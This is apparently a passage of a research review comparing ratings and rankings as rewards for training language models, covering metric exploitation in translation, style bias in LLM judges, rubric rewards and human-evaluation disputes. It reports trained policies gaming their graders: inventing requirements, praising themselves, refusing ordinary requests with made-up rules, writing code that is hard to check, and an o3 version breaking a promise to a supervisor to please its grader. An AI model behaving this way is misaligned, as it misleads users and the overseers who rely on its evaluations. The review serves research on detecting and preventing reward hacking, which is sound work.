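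In Czech–German, the human score fell slightly, from 86.8 to 85.6. In Egyptian Arabic, it fell from 74.0 to 34.6, while AutoRank improved from 8.6 to 4.1 (1 is best). Several things changed between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MetricX. But it suggests that optimizing metrics often improves translations and occasionally makes them much worse, and that the metric scores look similar in both cases.

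Some systems ranked higher with human judges than with automatic metrics. Alibaba's Algharb went from fourth by AutoRank to first with human judges in English–Chinese, and from sixth to second in English–Ukrainian. *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team also trained Algharb on a metric, CometKiwi, and used COMET to select among 100 translations. The team noticed that systems optimized this way can produce fluent translations with parts missing, so they added a word-matching score to the selection step.

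They report that this greatly reduced omissions. Their only figures are xCOMET scores, which rose from 77.96 to 79.33, and xCOMET is related to both metrics they had optimized. Algharb's human evaluation results are better evidence that the whole system worked, but not that the word matching was responsible.

### Which defenses work?

Combining several metrics is the most common defense, because a translation that one metric overrates may still score poorly on the others. Kovacs and colleagues confirmed this with human judges, who preferred translations chosen by an ensemble of metrics to those chosen by a single one. But Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward was already an ensemble, with a KL penalty, and AutoRank was also an ensemble. An ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes, and neural metrics are trained on much the same human ratings.

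An ensemble also doesn't guarantee stable training. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), on a related Tencent model, describes a reward that combines xCOMET, DeepSeek-V3 and a terminology check. Late in training, models tended to repeat themselves, which could make training collapse. For the next version, the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes replacing the single score with an LLM's separate scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit. This makes it easier to see which qualities raise a translation's score, but the same LLM can still misjudge all four.

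The choice of metrics also affects style. Google found that different mixtures of rewards made GemTrans's translations more literal or more creative, and it submitted the more creative version. One researcher reviewed 40 of the system's English–Serbian documents for Kocmi and colleagues. The researcher marked 5.7% of the words as exceptionally idiomatic, a higher share than in the human translation, but marked 9.6% as errors.

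It takes little effort to keep one metric out of training and selection, and that metric can reveal inflated scores, as ReMedy did for Laniqo. The held-out metric should work differently from those in the reward. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the simpler spBLEU revealed a problem that xCOMET did not, even though spBLEU is the worse metric on ordinary translations. A held-out metric stops being independent if developers repeatedly use it to choose models.

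Checks for particular failures, such as output in the wrong language or missing words, work well against those failures. But someone has to notice a failure before they can write a check for it, and each check can introduce a new weakness.

Rewards based on error spans aim to give more precise feedback. Ramos and colleagues (2025) used the errors that xCOMET marks to reward or penalize individual tokens. According to Liu and colleagues, this worked better than one score for the whole sentence. In principle, the policy then learns which words to change instead of inferring this from many sentence scores.

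However, the marks are not very accurate. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) reports that xCOMET marks too many errors, and that this is a major reason it locates them poorly. Each false mark would push the policy away from a correct word. Discarding xCOMET's lowest-confidence marks made the rest more accurate but worsened its ranking of whole translations. Subtracting points for each marked error can also reward a translation for leaving out a difficult phrase, unless the metric reliably marks omissions.

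Human checks are the only defense here that doesn't depend on another metric, and they needn't cover every output. If the metric's score keeps rising across saved versions of the policy but people stop preferring the newer ones, further training is probably exploiting the metric. Google's 2016 result suggests that 500 sentences may be too few to detect a small change, though far fewer would reveal a model that answers in the wrong language.

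In 2025, WMT used AutoRank, a ranking based on automatic metrics, to choose which systems people would evaluate, and reserved some places for the best small, open models. A system optimized for the metrics could therefore take a place from one that people would have preferred.

### An absolute scale is not enough

Most of the neural metrics in these cases, including COMET, learned from absolute ratings, so in principle their scores have a fixed meaning, but only for translations like those that people rated. MetricX's score of −2.36 for a Korean translation was on the right scale and looked normal, so rejecting every score below −5 would not have caught it.

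Liu and colleagues gave wrong-language outputs a score of −25, but GRPO uses only the differences between scores for the same sentence. When all eight outputs for a sentence were in the wrong language, even this penalty gave the policy no training signal.

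## Are ratings or rankings easier for a model to exploit?

Most of the translation metrics in the last section scored outputs one at a time, so their failures don't show whether comparing outputs would have been safer. One experiment suggests it would have been less safe, because irrelevant changes in style misled LLM judges far more often when they compared responses than when they scored them separately. That experiment didn't train a model against the judges, but in experiments that did, models exploited both comparisons and separate scores.

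### Style that changes the verdict

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied what they call distracted evaluation, in which an irrelevant feature changes a judge's verdict on the one thing it was told to assess, such as whether a response follows the user's instructions. The features they tested were an assertive tone, wordy and complicated phrasing, and flattery.

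The judges were four open models, two with 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. In the absolute protocol, the judge scored one response from 1 to 7. In the pairwise protocol, it picked one of two responses or called a tie. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and combined its answers.

One test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with responses from six chatbots. The researchers recorded which response in each pair the judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to add one of the features without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The rewritten response became the winner this often:

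| Feature added | Absolute scores | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordiness | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattery | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

A second test used 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Software can check these rules, so the researchers knew which responses followed them. When both responses in a pair followed all three rules and differed only in style, the right verdict was a tie. Absolute scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, but pairwise judges called a tie in only 2% to 7%.

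### Fewer flips or less sensitivity?

A low flip rate is good only if the judge still detects real differences. Suppose two responses are otherwise equal, but an assertive tone adds 0.3 points to a judge's impression of one of them on the 7-point scale. If the judge compares them directly and makes no other errors, it picks the assertive one every time. If it rounds each impression to a whole number, the scores differ only when a rounding boundary falls between the two impressions, which happens about 30% of the time. The bias is the same in both cases, and rounding would hide a real 0.3-point improvement as often as it hides the bias.

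Rounding doesn't remove the incentive either. The assertive response still scores about 0.3 points higher on average, so a policy that receives thousands of scores in training could learn to sound assertive.

It is unclear how much of the result rounding explains. Tripathi and colleagues describe the absolute score as an average of the seven possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Such averages would almost never tie, so the high tie rates presumably come from whole-number scores. If they counted flips using the fractional averages, rounding can't explain why there were so few.

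Their accuracy test is better evidence for absolute scoring. They paired a response that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Absolute and pairwise scoring could both identify the better response, especially when the other broke more rules. When they made the flawed response assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, particularly with one or two broken rules, while the accuracy of absolute scores barely changed. The absolute scores were therefore sensitive enough to detect a broken rule even in an assertive response.

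However, a judge can check whether a response has three paragraphs without seeing another response. In the *RankME* experiment, ordinary ratings also worked best for a concrete question, whether a sentence contained the required facts. The advantage of ratings may not extend to subtler differences in quality.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could climb a leaderboard this way. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots under each protocol, made the responses of the bottom three more assertive, and ranked all six again. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably under pairwise judging, but the shifts were smaller under absolute scoring.

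The ranking from absolute scoring was more stable, but it looks less accurate. Its bottom three were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. That put GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, below Alpaca-13B, a small and much weaker one.

The experiment has other limits. The judges did not reason step by step before answering. The experiment also lacked a control in which a model rewrote the losing response without adding a distracting feature, so some flips may have happened because rewriting improved the response overall. Most importantly, the researchers chose the features themselves, whereas training reinforces whatever raises the policy's reward, which may be something nobody thought to test.

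### When too many outputs get top marks

The case against absolute scores is that LLM judges often give the maximum. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, had two LLMs judge translations from seven test sets, either one at a time or in groups of up to four. These are the shares of translations that received the highest possible score:

| Judge | One at a time | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% to 64% | 22% to 40% |
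| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% to 47% | 3% to 13% |

If every output for a prompt gets the top score, GRPO has no differences to learn from. Judging translations together also made the rankings more accurate. On a set of difficult Chinese–English pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked an expert human translation above a weaker model's translation 51% of the time when it scored them separately, and 89% when it judged them together. Ties counted as errors, so some of that gap probably comes from tied scores.

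*Ordinal Credit Assignment* shows that a better judge can make this problem worse. Of its two LLM judges, the stronger was more accurate than the weaker at ranking attempts to land a spacecraft but less accurate at scoring them. The stronger judge gave 731 attempts a 9 and 274 a 0, so half the pairs it scored were ties, compared with 2.7% of the pairs it ranked.

Comparisons can also stop separating outputs if the opponent is badly chosen. *QUEST* (2026) tried both ratings and comparisons on a model that writes research reports, and neither gave a usable signal. A judge first marked each criterion as unmet, partly met or met, and about half the scores were close to the maximum. The judge then compared each report with one by a stronger model and answered "lose" nearly every time.

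Using the judge's probability instead of its verdict might help. Mahan and colleagues point out that, under the Bradley-Terry model, if a judge prefers an output to a fixed reference with probability $p$, the difference between their rewards is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A report with a 1% chance of beating the stronger model would get −4.6, and one with a 5% chance would get −2.9, even though the judge predicts that both will lose. This works only if the judge's small probabilities are meaningful.

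### Training against each kind of judge

To find out which protocol is easier to exploit, researchers have to train policies against both and judge the results with a separate measure of quality. Several have done so, but the setups they compared usually differed in more than the protocol.

Yang and colleagues trained a translation model on several rewards. Three came from models built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model, which had learned to judge only Chinese–English translation. A separate LLM, gpt-oss-120b, then scored the resulting translations:

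| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| LLM judge, one at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| LLM judge, whole group | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

When the LLM judge scored translations one at a time, the policy often answered in English instead of the target language. This did not happen with the group judge, perhaps because an English output stands out beside correct ones.

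But BLEURT and CometKiwi also score each translation separately, and neither caused a collapse. The LLM judge that scored translations separately was also much less accurate from the start, ranking 49% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 64% for the group judge. Judging outputs separately probably contributed to the collapse, but it can't be the whole cause.

Zhang and colleagues report an even larger advantage for comparisons. On travel planning, their model beat a set of baseline answers 16.4% of the time both before reinforcement learning and after training on separate scores, and 41.8% of the time after training on tournament ranks. Both methods used the same judge models and scoring criteria, but the judge that scored outputs separately received only the final answer, while the tournament judge also received the model's reasoning and tool use. This extra information may explain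 much of the gain.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained Chinese writing models with either a Bradley-Terry reward model, which scores each text separately, or an LLM judge, which critiques two texts and scores both. The Bradley-Terry model picked the better text more often on the team's test pairs (64.7% against 57.5% on creative writing). But the policy trained with it scored lower, 2.83 against 3.84, on a separate reward model that the team had found to agree well with people.

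The Bradley-Terry policy learned to pad its responses with explanations of why the text was good. These made up about 22% of its average response, compared with 4% for the policy trained on comparisons. Some of the Bradley-Terry policy's responses were gibberish, but it still scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark (8.87 against 8.29).

As with translation metrics, accuracy on a fixed test set didn't predict how well the reward would hold up in training. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of the protocol, because the pairwise judge also reasoned in writing and the two policies were trained with different algorithms. People found a smaller difference when they compared two models that had started from a better-trained policy. They preferred the one trained on comparisons in 28 cases and the other in 18, a gap that could easily be chance, and called 120 ties.

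The fairest comparison comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the true standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some judges scored single responses from 0 to 9, and others compared two. They also varied whether the judges reasoned before answering, then trained policies against these judges and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the results.

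Judges that answered immediately failed both when they scored single responses and when they compared pairs. The policy's reward kept rising while its evaluation by gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, even though the pairwise judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90% of test pairs. Using larger judges to score single responses delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Policies trained against judges that reasoned first learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b. It rated them highly under both protocols, and they seemed to do much better until the researchers read their outputs. The policy trained on separate scores refused ordinary requests, invented rules to justify the refusals and vouched for its own answers. The policy trained on comparisons also praised itself, and it altered the user's request by adding made-up requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer didn't. A policy can gain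 reward by making another answer look worse only when the judge compares answers.

Both tricks also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed model:

| Policy trained on | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |

The pairwise judge was twice as large as the one used for separate scores, so the table doesn't show that comparisons made the policy better at exploiting its judge. The results still show that using a different LLM for the final evaluation isn't enough to protect against exploitation. Training on comparisons also took about six times as long as training on separate scores.

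The choice between ratings and rankings may matter little when neither reward breaks down. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), switching from separate scores to comparisons with one randomly chosen output raised two benchmark results by 1.0 and 1.5 points, about the size of their margins of error.

### Position and length

Position bias affects only judges that receive several outputs at once. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first of two texts the higher score about 60% of the time, while their own judge initially favored the second.

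The usual correction for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, as Tripathi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. If the judge picks whichever response comes first both times, the result is a tie, which removes the bias but doesn't show which response is better.

Jia and colleagues trained their judge on pairs in both orders, and the rate at which it chose each position gradually approached 50%. Errors favoring the first position can cancel out errors favoring the second in that average, so they also adjusted the training to make the rate vary less from batch to batch.

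*Writing-RL* (2025) compared the policy's text with a strong reference and always put the policy's text second, where the judge was expected to be harsher. A constant handicap largely cancels when training uses only differences between outputs for the same prompt. The handicap could still waste data if it makes nearly every output lose.

Length bias affects both protocols. Telling the judge to ignore length doesn't eliminate the bias. Tripathi and colleagues gave that instruction in their formatting test, and the pairwise judges still favored wordier responses.

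In principle, comparisons could make length bias worse in training, because a judge that always prefers the longer of two responses keeps rewarding added length. On a 7-point scale, a response that already gets a 7 gains nothing by growing longer, so the ceiling that prevents a policy from improving can also prevent further exploitation. But Jia and colleagues' policy trained on comparisons wrote shorter responses than the one trained on separate scores, so the effect depends on the judge.

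Developers can subtract a penalty for excessive length during training or adjust for length statistically during evaluation, but correcting one bias leaves the others in place. Arena-Hard's "style control" statistically adjusts scores for length and formatting. It lowered the scores of Liu and colleagues' deceptive pairwise policy from above 95% to those in the table, which were still among the best on the benchmark.

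### Rubric rewards

A rubric replaces one overall score with a checklist written for the particular prompt. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge says the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that can also give credit for avoiding listed faults. A rubric for the "impatient advocate" sentence might look like this:

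| Criterion | Weight | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that she represents patients | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Keeps "impatient" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Is correct English | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.33 | 0.83 |

A rubric score is an absolute rating, since the judge needs only one response. As in error marking, a formula computes the score from small, specific judgments. But error marking subtracts points for any error, so it can reward a model for leaving things out. A rubric adds points for things its writer listed in advance, which tends to encourage a model to include more, because an extra sentence might satisfy another criterion and a false statement loses no points unless some criterion covers it.

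In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, criteria that rewarded a response for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content had 8.6%.

### Satisfying the checklist

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B checking the rubric. Three stronger LLMs then checked the same criteria. The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how often all three rejected them:

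| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that a response only implied, or accepted statements that were on topic but didn't make the exact point required.

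Judges can be this lenient even when a question has a definite answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes training small models on math problems. One model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points when it was rewarded for correct answers, but showed no clear gain when it was rewarded for answers that an LLM judge accepted. Late in training, the judges accepted 47% to 99% of wrong solutions.

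A more accurate judge only partly solved the problem for Mahmoud and colleagues. They had the three stronger LLMs compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model. The LLMs chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they weren't. On 7-point scales, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

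These comparisons are also LLM judgments, and the team trained only one model in each condition. But LLM judges usually favor longer answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the shorter ones here. The rubric had rewarded the model for covering more points and mostly failed to penalize the errors that came with them.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a rubric reward to see when a policy would start exploiting them. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478.

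The policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good responses, because training rewarded the feature and the quality together. The most natural biases, such as favoring confident answers, could therefore be the quickest for a policy to exploit.

Self-praise did the most damage. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, before training on medical questions. After training, it scored 47.4 without the planted bias and 36.1 with it. In a similar experiment on following instructions, self-praise lowered the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 33.3 to 23.7 but raised the score on Arena-Hard from 8.5 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's pairwise judge favored the same features as the biased reward, which is roughly what Tripathi and colleagues' results would lead us to expect.

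Rubrics didn't stop policies from exploiting weak judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments either. Giving an untrained judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 0.42 to 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha). Further training raised agreement to 0.90, but policies still learned to exploit the judge.

Some newer methods change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimizing for the same set. *RubricArmor* (2026) is designed to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. Neither method can penalize a fault that no criterion mentions.

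*Rubric Dropout* also recommends having a stronger judge from another model family score the policy's responses every 20 training steps. If one judge is just more lenient, the gap between their scores stays constant. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy is probably exploiting the reward. Liu and colleagues' deceptive policies would have passed this check because they fooled the stronger judge too, but reading some of their outputs revealed the problem.

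## Where do both kinds of judgment fail?

Ratings and rankings both depend on judges noticing what is wrong with an output. If judges see too little of the text or are persuaded by a confident tone, changing the format of their answers doesn't help them catch the errors they missed. It also doesn't settle what to do when judges want different things.

### The human-parity dispute

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers had rated the translations from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time and in random order, with the Chinese source beside each. The researchers declared "human parity" because the average scores for human and machine translations did not differ significantly, a standard that is easier to meet with a less sensitive test.

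Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that isolated sentences were hiding the machine's mistakes. They had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations, sometimes one sentence at a time and sometimes as whole articles of about eight sentences. These are the shares of judgments that favored the human translation, leaving out ties:

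| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which expresses the meaning better? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

When judging meaning, the translators had no significant preference between human and machine translations of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. One article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who reads only one of these sentences can't tell that the name changes.

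The experiment was small, and Läubli and colleagues excluded half the raters from the single-sentence results because those raters might have recognized sentences from the articles. If the remaining judgments were independent, the 13-point shift on meaning is larger than chance would usually produce, but the 8-point shift on English is not.

### Context, expertise or the choice of texts?

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

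They had two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each sentence. The judges worked through each article in order and could see the neighboring sentences. TrueSkill, the method WMT once used for its rankings, gave these scores:

| Source text | Judges | Human | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally English | All | 0.77 | 1.06 |
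| Originally Chinese | All | 1.94 | 1.20 |
| Originally Chinese | Professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 |
| Originally Chinese | Researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 |

The human translation was significantly better on text originally written in Chinese. On text originally written in English, Microsoft's small lead was not significant.

The professionals saw a larger difference than the researchers did and agreed with each other more (kappa 0.254 against 0.130). The gap in agreement is partly due to one researcher who judged only 18 of the 49 articles. Among judges who finished all the articles, kappa was 0.265 for the professionals and 0.196 for the researchers. Two professionals are also too few to separate the effect of training from individual differences, though an earlier comparison of crowd and expert ratings by Freitag and colleagues also suggests that training matters.

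Toral and colleagues also reanalyzed Microsoft's ratings. Human translations led by about 5 points out of 100 on text originally written in Chinese, and the lead was significant when they analyzed those sentences alone. The lead disappeared on text originally written in English. Crowd workers rating isolated sentences had therefore detected a difference, but mixing in the easier texts, which were originally in English, had hidden it.

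Context and the choice of texts both mattered, and expertise probably did too. There is no sign that ranking was better than rating. Neither study changed only the format, but when the professionals in Läubli and colleagues' study ranked single sentences from original Chinese texts, they still found no significant difference in meaning.

WMT has since adopted the main remedies. In 2025, according to Kocmi and colleagues, all source texts were originally written in the source language, and professional annotators judged the translations in the context of whole documents. Even so, human translations reached the top cluster in only 6 of 15 language pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14. Microsoft's claim was premature in 2018, but human translators no longer have a reliable lead, even under the better protocol. The order isn't settled, since translation from scratch came first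 in the pooled analysis of WMT's 2026 data.

### Learning to convince the judge

Judges can also be wrong about an output even when they see all of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes this more likely. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

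For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of single answers and the other on pairwise preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they imitated a hurried human judge by rewarding any program that passed two simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
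|---|---|---|
| Questions, single judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, pairwise preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 points, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. In the first row, the judges did worse than a coin flip. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so their errors weren't due to a lack of effort.

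The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to stop contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. One of its programs passed all four tests that a judge wrote for it but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

Neither ratings nor preferences prevented the problem. The two reward models learned from different people and different tasks, though, so their similar results don't show that ratings and preferences are equally easy to exploit. In the final evaluation, people judged one output at a time, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a second answer would have helped them spot the errors.

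Wen and colleagues tried two remedies. Rewarding the models for correct outputs instead of convincing ones made them more accurate, and people accepted far fewer additional errors. But developers can do this only when they can check the answer. Wen and colleagues also trained a detector on the model's internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect at recognizing a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than chance.

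### Confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, isolated the effect of tone. They told chatbots to answer cautiously, normally or assertively, and had crowd workers mark the errors. They then checked some of the same outputs themselves. These are the shares of outputs with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
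|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers' error counts put the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers' counts. The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per tone and knew what they were testing, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the crowd workers clearly missed most of the errors in the assertive answers.

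This happened despite several precautions. The workers saw two answers side by side, rated the factual accuracy of each one separately, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Asking for overall quality would probably have been worse, because in a related experiment Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. They suggest using trained, well-motivated annotators, but did not test this. LLM judges aren't an obvious substitute, since an assertive tone misleads them too.

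### Siding with the grader

Wen and colleagues' models learned habits that happened to persuade people. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run.

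A model that follows its grader looks the same as one that follows its developers whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore made them conflict. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Both then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a coding task that they could finish only by using it. This is how often they broke the promise:

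| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 78 points, compared with 16 for the early version. The same trend appeared with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or leadership, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

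The evidence comes from one training run without safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks. The study also did not compare ratings with rankings. But a model that has learned to look for what the grader rewards could do so with either method, and scoring its ordinary outputs more accurately wouldn't reveal that it was doing so.

Højmark and colleagues offer a way to detect the problem but not to fix it. Their measure rose from 33 to 86 points for a model that another organization's training had taught to cheat on coding tests. They hope developers can use it as a warning during training.

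### When judges want different things

Judges can also disagree without being wrong, because an answer that is good for one person can be bad for another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, but poorer students may depend on that information.

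Suppose 60% of the judges are well off and 40% are not, and they would rate two answers out of 10 like this:

| | Well-off judges (60%) | Low-income judges (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaves out the grants | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |
| B: mentions the grants | 7 | 9 | 7.8 |

A wins 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores A higher, by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. A model trained on the average ratings scores B higher, by 2.2 points. Only the ratings reflect how much the grants matter to the minority.

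One group liked A and the other found it nearly useless, but neither reward model shows that there are two groups. A's 60% win rate could also come from judges who each prefer A 60% of the time, and its average of 5.6 could also come from judges who all found it mediocre.

Ratings can also lose this advantage. If each judge rated only these two answers, standardizing each judge's scores would turn every pair into +1 and −1, erasing the evidence that one group cares more. The averages would be +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, so A would win again. With more answers per judge, the effect would be weaker. Judges could also exaggerate. If the well-off judges gave A a 10 and B a 1, A would win by 6.8 to 4.2.

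### A third answer can change the winner

With more than two answers, comparisons can also produce a ranking that goes against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if judges compare all pairs equally often and provide plenty of data, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

Add answer C, which discusses almost nothing but grants. The well-off judges prefer A to B and B to C, and the low-income judges prefer B to C and C to A:

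| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A still beats each of the others, but B now has the highest average, so the reward model scores B highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that wins every head-to-head vote. The result depends on which answers the developer happened to include, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

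Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the college example, a cautious developer could compare the low ends of the ranges and choose B, because its lowest rating is 7 and A's is 2.

They tested this on a dataset that combined two kinds of comparison. Some judges had chosen the more helpful response, and others the less harmful one, but the reward model couldn't tell which. The researchers then gave it pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help:

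| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Predicts a range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Predicts a range, compares the low ends | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range did not help by itself. The improvement came from being cautious, which also lowered accuracy on ordinary prompts by 2 points. A cautious rule suits cases where one group's objection should count heavily, such as harmful advice, but it would also let a few judges block an answer that nearly everyone else likes. The researchers tested only which responses the reward model preferred, and did not train a chatbot with it.

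### Outputs that are very good or very long

As outputs improve, the differences between them shrink, but judges' errors don't necessarily shrink with them. In the contrastive ESA experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb were only 0.6 points apart. The random error in one annotator's score was about 9 points. If the same person scores both translations of each segment, the difference between the averages reaches twice its standard error after about

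$$n=\left(\frac{2\times 9\sqrt{2}}{0.6}\right)^2\approx 1{,}800$$

segments. The experiment had 97. Comparisons wouldn't solve this. If annotators picked winners from the same impressions, the better system would win 52% of the time, and the same level of confidence would take about 2,800 comparisons.

In 2025, WMT used harder texts to address this. A model used only the source text to estimate how difficult each document would be to translate, and the organizers kept the hardest news, speech and social media documents. Literary texts, which did not go through this selection, were the easiest. That suggests the selection worked, although speech was probably hardest because the automatic transcripts contained errors. Harder texts help separate systems in an evaluation, but they don't help a reward model choose between two nearly perfect answers to an easy request.

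Judges also struggle with long outputs because they run out of time. Wen and colleagues gave judges three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the judges were wrong about 41% to 43% of the answers even before training made the answers more misleading.

Comparing reports could make judges miss more errors. Suppose two reports each make 20 claims, and one report contains a single false claim. A judge with time to check ten claims has a 50% chance of finding it if they check only the faulty report, but a 25% chance if they split the checks evenly between both. If the judge misses the false claim, the reports look equally accurate, and the judge will call a tie or choose by style.

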